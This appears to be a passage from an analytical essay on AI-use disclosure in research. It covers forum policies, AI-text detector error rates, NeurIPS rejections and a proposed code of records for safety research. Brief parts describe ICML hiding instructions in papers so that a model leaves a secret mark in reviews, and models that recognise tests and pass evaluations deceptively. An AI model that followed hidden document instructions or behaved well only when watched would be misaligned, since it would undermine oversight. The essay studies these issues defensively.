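Supporters of broad disclosure also argue that writers owe it to their readers. Fairless (2026) made this case in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community where people also post AI safety research. Reasoning transparency means showing readers how a writer reached a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. Writers on the forum often state how long they spent on their research and how deeply they looked into the question, and Fairless wants them to describe their AI use in the same way.

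Fairless thinks that people owe it to others to say when they are not speaking in their own voice. Fairless also argues that language models make frequent mistakes and are good at making poor work look legitimate, so signs of care such as fluent prose and tidy formatting are less reliable than they used to be. A prominent note about AI use would help readers decide how sceptical to be, and in technical work it might encourage someone to check the details or repeat the study. Fairless starts the post with such a note, and reports writing the draft and using Claude and Grammarly for a light copyedit.

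A commenter called River disagreed, comparing the proposal to making writers reveal whether they had used Microsoft Word, Google Docs or a typewriter. River argued that the human author is responsible for the accuracy of the claims whatever the tool, so the tool should not affect how much anyone trusts those claims.

Fairless conceded part of this, saying it would be ridiculous to expect people to disclose using a dictionary, and preferred to leave the matter to social norms. But Fairless asked River to imagine reading 80 pages of calculations by an author who had used a calculator that often made random errors. In theory the author would have checked everything, but Fairless worried that many authors don't, and so would rather know about the calculator. Fairless added that papers already routinely disclose the code and software packages behind their results.

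The calculator comparison is a good answer to River. Responsibility determines who takes the blame after someone finds an error, but readers have to decide what to check before then. In some safety studies, the comparison understates the problem. If a calculator makes random errors, repeating the sum will probably expose them. A grader that scores half-truths as honest answers will probably do so on every run, so repeating the test would only make the wrong number look more reliable.

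The example doesn't support declaring everything, though. A reader of those 80 pages would want to know which calculations the author did by machine, but would learn nothing useful from a note that the author also used a spell checker. Hosseini and colleagues similarly objected that blanket statements about writing cast doubt on a whole paper without showing where to look. A task-by-task declaration partly meets that objection because it can direct a reader to the grading, though not to the particular grades that are wrong.

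Another commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, wanted the forum to add a discreet, mandatory disclosure field, perhaps a menu where writers choose their level of AI involvement. Someone else asked why a note like the one at the top of Fairless's post wouldn't be enough, and Torres Latorre answered that such notes depend on each writer's willingness to add them. A mandatory menu would solve that problem but would lose detail. The team that tested Model T wrote its own prose and left the grading to AI, so no single level would describe its work well.

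### A planned global standard

Researchers who submit to several venues currently have to learn a different rule for each. A group formed through the World Conference on Research Integrity is trying to replace these rules with a shared standard. In *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) compare declaring AI use to declaring funding and conflicts of interest. Their project has the support of COPE, the International Science Council, the Global Young Academy and STM, an association of academic publishers that issued its own classification of AI uses in September 2025.

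The group planned three rounds of consultation. In the first, which ended in February 2026, participants broadly agreed that existing principles of research integrity apply to AI as they do to other sophisticated software, and that nobody should be stigmatised merely for using AI. They disagreed about whether disclosure is mainly for accountability, reproducibility or ethical transparency. The purpose affects what a statement should contain. For example, it should include the prompts and model versions if readers need to reproduce the test of Model T, and say who checked the grades if they need to hold a person accountable.

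In the second round, which ran from July to October 2026 after two sessions at the May conference in Vancouver, Weaver and colleagues proposed 18 categories of task, from generating ideas to editing the manuscript. The categories only provide a shared vocabulary, and the proposal's test of substantive influence still determines whether an author must declare a use. The group kept that test qualitative because it saw no clear way to calculate what proportion of a study AI had influenced.

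The proposal handles code better than ICLR's lists do, because it has a single category for generating, refining and auditing code. Grading a model's answers is still hard to place, since it could be data creation, data collection or qualitative analysis. Weaver and colleagues plan to define each category and would let fields add subdivisions, so safety researchers could add one for grading.

In their consultation, Weaver and colleagues also ask where the information should go. Authors could describe AI use in the relevant parts of the paper, as they would any other tool, or gather it all in a separate statement. Describing the grader in the methods section would keep its details near the results it produced, but a reader might have to search the whole paper for other uses. A separate statement is easier to find and compare, but it may encourage compliance over real explanation, and singling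 out AI may seem obsolete once everyone uses it. Weaver and colleagues also offer the option of allowing both, which would suit the test of Model T. The researchers could explain how the grader worked in the methods section and direct readers there from the statement.

Participants at the Vancouver sessions ranked verification of AI outputs as the greatest accountability risk. The consultation's sample statements range from a general assurance that the authors reviewed everything to an account of how one named author reran all the analyses and compared the results with the raw data. The consultation also asks whether authors should report what they could not check, and whether they kept prompts, logs or audit trails. Critics consider this much documentation too burdensome. They are probably right about papers that used AI only to tidy references, but a study like the test of Model T needs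 the detailed statement, because readers can't judge the 0.6% without it.

The third round, planned for late 2026 and early 2027, is meant to refine a draft called the Vancouver Standard. The standard will apply only to peer-reviewed research articles, because Weaver and colleagues expect agreeing on those to be hard enough. They hope it will inspire standards for other kinds of research output. Until those exist, a safety team that published its results in a system card or a forum post would fall outside the standard, even if it had used AI in the same way as a team that published in a journal.

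## The case for human-written text, enforced by AI detectors

In March 2026 LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, began automatically rejecting posts that score too high on an AI detector, unless the author has put the AI's words in labelled blocks. The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, went further that year and rejected 178 submissions. The organisers of both care about who chose the words, which ACM and the NeurIPS main track treat as hardly worth declaring.

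### Writing as testimony

LessWrong's moderators drew on an argument from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum. When a person publishes a claim, readers assume that the person believes it, has good reasons for it and will answer questions about it. Readers also remember who has been right before, and on which subjects. If a model chose the words, perhaps nobody believes the claim. An author asked why they are so confident may have to admit that they didn't write that line and aren't confident in it.

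Human-written text matters most for claims that readers can't check. A researcher might read 50 transcripts of a safety test and report that the model "rarely seemed to recognise the test". Readers without the transcripts have to rely on the researcher's judgment, much of which is expressed by the word "rarely". If an AI editing the paragraph added that word, readers are relying on a judgment the researcher never made.

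TsviBT also wants readers to be able to trace claims back to their origin. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of something they heard from Eve, there is only one witness. Similarly, if ten researchers ask the same model whether a monitoring method works and publish its answer under their own names, readers will think they have ten independent opinions. This is a danger in AI safety, where expert opinion is often the best evidence about risks that nobody has yet observed.

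One objection to requiring human-written text is that an author can read what a model wrote, agree with it and adopt it. Dawn Drescher made a version of this argument in the comments on Tremlett and Francis's *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026). Busy senior researchers sometimes talk a subject through with junior colleagues, who then write the article, and Drescher didn't see why ghostwriting by an AI deserved more attention than that.

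TsviBT argues that authors shouldn't publish surprising claims from an AI text without investigating them, and that authors who have investigated them could write something better. If the text has no surprising claims, there is little reason to post it. But TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as the author changes more of the text, so the dispute is partly about whether authors notice what needs changing.

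Some evidence suggests that people who use a model to polish their writing could easily miss a change in content. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish human-written reviews and found that the models sometimes added new content. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper under review, set a word limit longer than the draft, or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. A reviewer who thought the model had only improved the grammar could have submitted an opinion they didn't hold.

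### LessWrong's two rules

LessWrong's 2025 rule required people who used AI for writing help to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or an hour for a 3,000-word post. They couldn't include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and they had to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. They could also put AI text in a collapsible section if they labelled it.

Moderators could see the style of a text, but not how long the author had spent on it or how much the author understood. They later acknowledged that the rule had in practice been a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

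The moderators announced the current rule in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. It treats the following as AI output:

- text that a model wrote
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited

Authors must put all of this in blocks that name the model. They don't have to label text that a model only lightly edited, code, or their own account of facts and arguments that a model helped them find. The site scans everything outside the blocks and automatically rejects a post that scores above a threshold. Established users used to be exempt, and the moderators said they would also lower the threshold.

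A footnote on "substantially" reads, "We'll know it when we see it." Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, was more specific in the comments, placing the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

The announcement included a block that Claude had written, in a slightly different font, and several readers missed where it ended or didn't notice it at all. A moderator explained that the design was subtle on purpose, so that curious readers could find out who wrote a passage without a constant reminder. That subtlety fits poorly with the testimony argument, because a reader who misses the change of font will mistake the model's words for the author's.

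### Neel Nanda's objection

The best-known objector was Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the audio to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He listed four of his popular posts, including a guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, that had substantial AI help and that he thought he would have had to label. He argued that readers would have taken the label as a sign that the text was worthless, so he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He proposed letting authors choose from a range of tags showing how much AI was involved.

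A moderator replied that such a tag would achieve almost none of the rule's aims. LessWrong posts often report experiences such as being surprised by a result, and a reader who learns that a post is 50% AI-written still can't tell whether the surprise was real. Nanda then suggested a declaration that the author stands by the piece as much as if they had written it themselves. The moderator said this was roughly the right standard, but didn't trust authors to judge whether they had met it, because even users with high karma, the forum's measure of reputation, got it wrong too often. Nanda found this plausible, since he had never noticed a heavily AI-written piece that was done well.

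Another user was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, using much the same method with Claude, and saw no loss of quality. The user later reread the drafts, found them basically useless, and began rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their overly sketchy dictation rather than Claude, but their initial judgment of the drafts is still an example of the overconfidence that worried the moderators.

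The moderators decided that Nanda's posts were fine. Habryka said he hadn't been thinking of dictation when he considered the policy, and that light editing of a transcript didn't need a block. All four posts had also scored 0.0 on the site's detector. The outcome is sensible, but it shows that the written rule differs from the one the moderators apply. The written rule is about how an author produced the text, and on a plain reading it seemed to cover Nanda. The moderators relied on the detector score and their own sense of the prose, neither of which records how he worked.

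### How AI detectors work and err

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since AI writing tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are classifiers, which learn from examples to sort texts into categories. Pangram, the commercial detector that LessWrong, the EA Forum and NeurIPS have all used, is a classifier. According to Saha and colleagues, its makers trained it on a very large collection of human texts paired with AI-written counterparts, and newer versions also estimate how heavily an AI edited a text.

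Some of the signals are simple, such as how often a word appears. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. Plenty of people use both words, so a detector has to combine many such signals to provide useful evidence about an author.

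Pangram very rarely flags text that a person wrote without any AI help. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found it was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Their test texts included blogs, novels and résumés but no academic papers, according to their business school, Chicago Booth.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) provide better evidence for academic prose in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They ran Pangram 3.3.2, the version NeurIPS used, on 5,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018. It flagged one, so the false-positive rate for such abstracts is probably no higher than about 0.11%. The Decoder reported that in a smaller test by Epoch AI, a research group, Pangram raised no false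 alarms on 495 human-written passages, a third of them scientific.

Pangram misses AI text much more often than it flags human text, and its miss rate depends on which model wrote the text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) gives a reported miss rate of 0.14% for Pangram 3.3. But when Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts from lists of key points, Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Authors who break a rule may therefore escape detection because of the model they used.

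Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors to test how new model releases affect detection. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of rewrites by the last of those models, but only 3.8% of rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary was very different. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, caught nearly all rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so anyone who relies on its successor needs new tests.

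Authors can also deliberately evade detection. Saha and colleagues ran fully AI-generated reviews through a commercial tool that rewords text to look human. The share that Pangram labelled "AI" fell from 100% to 44.6%, although it labelled another 48.2% "Mixed".

If a rule permits light editing, the most important texts are those a person wrote and a model polished. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished reviews as fully AI-generated. The rate was 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing and 5.5% when a Qwen model did. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports far higher rates. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after light AI editing. It also flagged 80% of lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

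Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as light editing. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, discarded reviews that grew by more than a quarter, and counted only the label "AI" as a flag. A forum can't control its authors' prompts this way. The false positive rate for permitted editing varies, and a low rate for untouched human text is a poor predictor of it.

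### The NeurIPS position paper track

The 2026 rule for the NeurIPS position paper track let authors use AI in their research but required people to write the paper, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs argued that AI text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers with the work of checking it. Readers can't tell whether an author has verified every line.

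To enforce the rule, the chairs ran the submissions through Pangram. It divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if people wrote many of its sentences.

The chairs compared the results with earlier papers and other venues:

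| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| ACM FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACM FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

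The 2022 FAccT papers are the most useful comparison. They resemble position papers in style and appeared before ChatGPT, and none of them reached 50%, so Pangram isn't simply reacting to argumentative academic prose. The 2025 FAccT figures are harder to interpret because those papers had been accepted, while the 2026 position papers were new submissions. Reviewers may have rejected some AI-written submissions to FAccT.

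A window of 300 words might be flagged because of a few sentences, so the chairs ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. The share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also missed more AI text. All ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test scored 100% with the standard windows, but only seven reached 90% with the smaller ones. The chairs accepted these misses in order to accuse fewer people wrongly. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tested detectors on mathematical text, also found the later Pangram 4 especially weak on short passages.

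They then combined the scores with other information about the authors:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
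| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless authors supplied evidence | 123 |

The first three rows make up the 178 rejections, or 18.4% of submissions. The other 123 papers, 12.7% of submissions, could avoid rejection if their authors showed by 15 June that people had developed the substance, for instance with a version history.

The published numbers don't quite match. If 12.7% of submissions scored 90% or more with the smaller windows, that is about 123 papers, yet the chairs list only 77 in the first row. Some of the others may be in the second row, because they also met one of its conditions, but the chairs don't explain the difference.

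With the smaller windows, 62.3% of submissions had at least half their windows flagged. The chairs were lenient with about 300 of these papers, which faced neither penalty.

The third row is meant to catch authors who lied about using AI or left the question blank, but its false positives would do the most harm to authors who had followed the rule most strictly. An author who truthfully declared no AI use, but whose style happened to resemble a model's, would have the paper rejected at a score of 50%. Someone who admitted using AI could score 79% and still go on to review, unless another condition applied.

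### How well the chairs tested the detector

Before rejecting any submissions, the chairs tested how Pangram classified different kinds of AI help. They took one random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways, from proofreading it to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses but did flag the clearly forbidden ones. When GPT-5.5 completed part of a passage, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

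None of the ten copy-edited passages was flagged, but with so small a sample, the true flag rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). The chairs tested six uses that they considered clearly or arguably permissible. Treating these as 60 separate trials would lower the upper limit to about 5%, but the same ten passages appear in each use, so the trials aren't independent.

The chairs also cited internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, about one of the 970 or so submissions would be a false alarm. The PNAS abstracts support a rate of about that size, but only for text written without AI. The track allowed AI copy-editing, and the ten passages leave the false positive rate for copy-edited text very uncertain.

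The test does count against the most alarming estimate. If Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited passages under the chairs' conditions, the chance of ten clean results would be about 1 in 27,000. At the 3.1% rate that Saha and colleagues found, ten clean results would happen about 73% of the time.

Both figures describe short texts, but the chairs rejected whole papers. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 of the smaller windows. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of them, it would flag about 16. If the errors were independent, the chance of it flagging 48, or 80%, would be practically zero. Saha and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that their findings need not contradict the rejections. They add that errors within a paper may not be independent, because an author's style runs through all of it. Errors may also not be independent if an author has one model copy-edit every page with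 the same prompt, which the rule allowed.

A better test would be for the chairs to have several models copy-edit 300 whole papers from before ChatGPT and count how many then scored 80% or more. If none did, the true rate of such scores would probably be below 1%. Without that test, the high thresholds and the clean result for FAccT 2022 make it likely that most of the 178 papers broke the rule. But a few authors may have done nothing wrong, and they had no standard right of appeal.

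ICML had firmer evidence that year for enforcing a different rule, under which some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. Saha and colleagues explain that the organisers hid instructions in the papers telling a model to leave a secret mark in any review it wrote. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports 795 reviews that broke the rule, each checked by a person, and 497 submissions rejected as a result. The method works because reviewers give the model a file the organisers have prepared. Conferences can't use it on submissions, because authors start from their own files.

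### The EA Forum's labels

On 7 May 2026 the EA Forum began requiring authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post, but it dropped this approach within two months. Tremlett and Francis, writing for the moderators, had described it as a middle course between banning AI text and leaving readers to vote it down. They had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, and they wanted readers to know that text was AI-written before spending time on it.

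Some authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary disclosure notes. A commenter called Austin thought the site's warning was scaring people into disclosing everything. Other authors posted low-effort AI text under a note saying that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it. Those notes did more damage because they gave readers a false reason to trust the post.

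On 3 July the forum dropped the requirement. Pangram now scans each post, and the site marks it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unmarked. The moderators use these broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. The site doesn't label comments, but the moderators still ask people to disclose AI use in them.

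Authors can see the label before posting by saving a draft, which also helps people who want to reword AI text until the label disappears. An author who disagrees with the label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation, but Tremlett and Francis don't specify what evidence would settle a dispute. A wrong label harms an author less than a rejected paper, but it can still drive readers away. Nick Laing, a regular commenter, said he probably wouldn't read a post if a model had written half the words.

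The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide who needed to disclose, and found it "remarkably accurate". They usually had no independent way of knowing who had written a post, so their impression is weak evidence of its accuracy. The "Partly" label deserves the most caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT was very low for the label "AI" but much higher when "mixed" also counted.

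### What a detector misses in safety research

AI detectors check only a paper's wording, but the evidence in a safety paper comes from experiments. In the deception study described earlier, the researcher who let a model write the faulty grading code but wrote the paper by hand could publish it on LessWrong without a label. If the researcher had instead written and checked the grader and let a model draft the paper, nearly all of the text would have to go in a block labeled as AI-written, so the rule would warn readers about the version with the sounder result.

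These rules about prose leave out AI use in research, partly by design. LessWrong's definition of AI output excludes code and AI-assisted research, and the position paper track allowed AI in the research behind a paper. The omission becomes a problem if readers take an unlabelled post as a sign that people did the work behind it.

Detectors also flag human ideas that a model put into words. Saha and colleagues had models expand the main points of human-written reviews, using the paper under review. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed". A researcher who designed and ran an experiment and gave a model detailed notes to write up could expect a similar label. The testimony argument supports that label when the notes are thin, because the model has to invent the missing reasoning, but when the notes already contain every claim and caveat, the label is little help in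 deciding whether to trust the findings.

Brad West objected on the EA Forum that one person can follow a model's mistaken research and describe it in their own words, while another can check all the reasoning and let the model do the phrasing. Laing answered that he cared about hearing from a person, and that readers could judge the quality of an argument for themselves but couldn't see whose words they were reading. That is a fair reason to want human prose in a discussion, but a weaker one for experiments, which readers often can't judge from the post alone.

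LessWrong's moderators featured a post on solar storms whose author had used AI in the research. A commenter then reported that an expert had found the post's plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post tentatively accepted that it contained more errors than he would have wanted. He still thought its main thesis was fine and that most complaints about the AI research missed the point.

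Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, caring far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words. They suggested that authors should flag any fact from a model that nobody had independently verified. No detector could enforce this rule, because a fact reads the same whether or not anyone has checked it.

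## The case for stricter records in safety research

An AI detector examines only the finished text, while records made during the research can show how a team reached its result. Navaie argues that safety research needs such records more than most fields do. In July 2026 he proposed the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), which sets out what the records should contain.

### Why a safety claim needs more support

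Safety researchers usually have to show that something doesn't happen, and such a finding is only as reliable as the search behind it. If a team reports that a coding assistant never sabotaged a project, readers need to know which kinds of sabotage the team looked for, how hard it tried to provoke them, and which results it left out. How the work was done is part of the evidence, which is a good reason to document safety research more fully than other research.

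A safety claim also has to cover the worst case. Navaie describes the risks as fat-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the possible harm, so average performance is little guide to them. He draws an analogy with aircraft designers, who aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He doesn't propose that figure as a target for AI, because nobody has base rates for AI catastrophes or a full list of the ways a model can fail.

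Testing alone can establish little about rare failures. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so the 300 clean trials in the earlier sabotage example were compatible with a rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean trials, and the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

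Even that assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If a dangerous model always recognised the test and behaved well, it would pass three million trials as easily as a safe one. Navaie says that a pass may be evidence of deception. This is true in a limited sense, because a pass rules out models that misbehave openly and so makes both safe and deceptive models more likely than before. AI companies take the problem seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

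Navaie wants independent reviewers to be able to reconstruct a claim, contest it and update it. He doesn't try to certify that a system is safe, because no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. He compares this to clinical trials, which can't include every kind of patient but follow rules that make their claims easier to check. The aim is realistic, but the benefit is indirect, because records of a bad test help only if somebody competent reads them.

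### The eight principles

The code has eight principles, several of which involve red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system or a claim fail.

| Principle | What researchers must do |
|---|---|
| P1: Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance; release code, data and tests, or give reasons for withholding them |
| P2: Full reporting | Report failures and null results; disclose funding, conflicts and special access; keep a public channel for corrections |
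| P3: Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to measured support |
| P4: Independent verification | Have outsiders replicate or attack the central claim, or release everything they need to do so |
| P5: Care of research files | Publish numbered versions with a permanent identifier, the software environment, notes on provenance and a named maintainer |
| P6: Red-teaming | Attack the system methodically under stated assumptions, and report what worked and what didn't |
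| P7: Uncertainty | Keep a register of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures, and state the remaining risk |
| P8: Relevance to decisions | State what the claim does and doesn't imply, and what should make people reconsider it |

A reviewer scores each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if the paper meets the standard. The reviewer may use only the paper, its appendices and linked material, and gives the lower score when in doubt. An offer of data "available on request" earns no credit unless the authors explain how to get it. In the deception study with the faulty grader, thorough checks by the researcher would earn a 1 for verification. A 2 would generally require testing by an outsider, who might have noticed the half-truths.

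Other standards start later in the research process than Navaie's code, which applies from the planning stage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets 28 criteria for how companies should report tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities.

### Tiers and tamper-evident records

Few exploratory projects could meet all eight principles, so the requirements depend on what a claim is for.

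| Tier | Kind of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas and hypotheses | Label conjectures; keep a simple uncertainty register; disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Experimental findings that steer research | Write an analysis plan; report all results; provide what others need to replicate the work |
| T2 | Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure | Get independent or adversarial verification; publish a red-team report; audit uncertainties; justify anything withheld |
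| T3 | Claims used to justify deployment or governance decisions | Follow all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for hazardous material |

At T3, authors also need tamper-evident provenance for the main events in a study, where feasible, meaning records that nobody can alter later without leaving a trace. One method uses a hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. If the deception researcher publishes the grader's hash before the first run and then rewrites the grader after seeing the results, the new file won't match the hash. A hash published only with the finished paper wouldn't reveal that change, because it would be computed from the rewritten grader. A hash also can't show that a file's contents were correct.

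A finding's tier can also change after the work is done. A measured deception rate might begin as a T1 finding and become a T3 claim a year later, when a company cites it in a system card. By then, the researcher can't create tamper-evident records of the original work. Anyone whose results might plausibly support a deployment decision should therefore keep T3 records from the first day, even though they may never be needed.

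### Where AI assistance would fit

The code asks nothing specific about AI assistance. A team could probably score well on every principle without mentioning that a model wrote its grader. Navaie does mention AI systems influencing researchers' beliefs, but as a topic outside the paper's scope. Still, a requirement to document AI assistance would fit easily into rules the code already has:

- **Provenance, under P2.** The log of main events could include the history of an AI-written grader.
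- **Special access, also under P2.** Authors must disclose access that an independent replicator wouldn't have. This would cover an unreleased company model that generated the scenarios. Authors could also state here whether the tested model helped, since that would make the result less independent.
- **Software environment, under P5.** Authors already have to specify the environment in which their code runs. They could add the name and version of any model that produced data or graded answers.

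The uncertainty register could cover the hardest case from the debate over narrow disclosure, in which a model suggests ten kinds of sabotage and the researcher tests only for those. An entry might read, "An AI model proposed all ten categories, and we did not search for others." Readers would then know that the tests might have gaps.

Tamper-evident provenance is required only from T3, which seems late for AI-assisted work. At T1, the replication materials would include the grading script, so a careful reader could find its mistake, but the team wouldn't have to show how it produced the script. Recording a model's name, its instructions and later edits takes little effort if the team does it while working, so T1 would be a better place for the requirement to start.

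### Dangerous and confidential material

Fuller records can also do harm. A study of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may contain prompts and replies that would help someone build one, and companies have trade secrets to protect. Navaie addresses both problems with a ladder of four disclosure levels:

- **L0:** authors publish the code, the tests, the overall results, a summary of the uncertainties and whatever data the law allows.
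- **L1:** they publish the same material with sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details removed, and log the reason.
- **L2:** they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who can try to replicate or break the result.
- **L3:** they announce that the material exists and why they are withholding it, and release it when the risk has fallen.

The idea is to separate evidence about a system from instructions for building or misusing it. In his analogy, drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects, but not how to make the drug.

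A committee would approve each restriction. It would include the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert, although a company's safety team could replace the expert when the knowledge is proprietary. Its members would record who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. They would sign a public log entry, and anyone could appeal the decision to a second committee, at least half of whose members were not on the first.

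These are sensible safeguards against calling something hazardous just because it is embarrassing. They work less well for commercial secrets, because the form covers misuse but not competition. A company that wanted to hide a training method from its rivals would have to present disclosure as a safety risk or leave the form largely blank.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how controlled access works in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. A few weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.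 Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is close to a public log of exceptions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Navaie thinks that disclosing that a restriction exists and the basic reason for it is enough to make the decision auditable. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Even when readers could learn that a decision rested on hidden evidence, they couldn't judge whether that evidence supported the conclusion.

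Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on grounds of commercial sensitivity. Brinsa also reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that a speedup above 2 was plausible. Under the disclosure ladder, a summary of the uncertainties stays public even when other details don't, so a doubt like that should have appeared in the public version too.

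Sharing material with outsiders also gives attackers more places to look for it. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an access key for public models in the first and probed METR's public systems in the second. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The ladder is still better than releasing everything or withholding material without explanation, but readers have to trust the outsiders' security as well as their judgment.

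### How much evidence there is

In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers alone. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the marker for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8%, so independent verification is probably uncommon if the ten papers are representative.

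The zero partly reflects what he counted. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so the original paper can't cite their replications. Checks also appear outside papers. METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, so outsiders do check some safety claims, including claims that matter for deployment.

Navaie also tested the scoring rubric on eight influential papers, chosen for variety rather than at random. A second person scored three of them, giving 24 scores to compare, and the two coders agreed on 83%. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Navaie accepts that this is a small overlap and that the coding was done in-house.

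The agreement may also be easier to achieve than it looks. All eight papers scored 0 on full reporting and on uncertainty, while proportionate claims and decision relevance averaged exactly 1 in every research area. Two coders who had learned the usual score for each principle would often agree, even if they couldn't tell a well-documented paper from a poorly documented one. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the group averages in the paper's table are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1.

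None of this tests whether stricter records make safety research more reliable. He plans to use more coders, then compare papers that follow the practices with similar papers that don't, and finally run a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory. For now, he describes the code as a well-specified proposal with a feasible scoring method.

### Cost, competition and box-ticking

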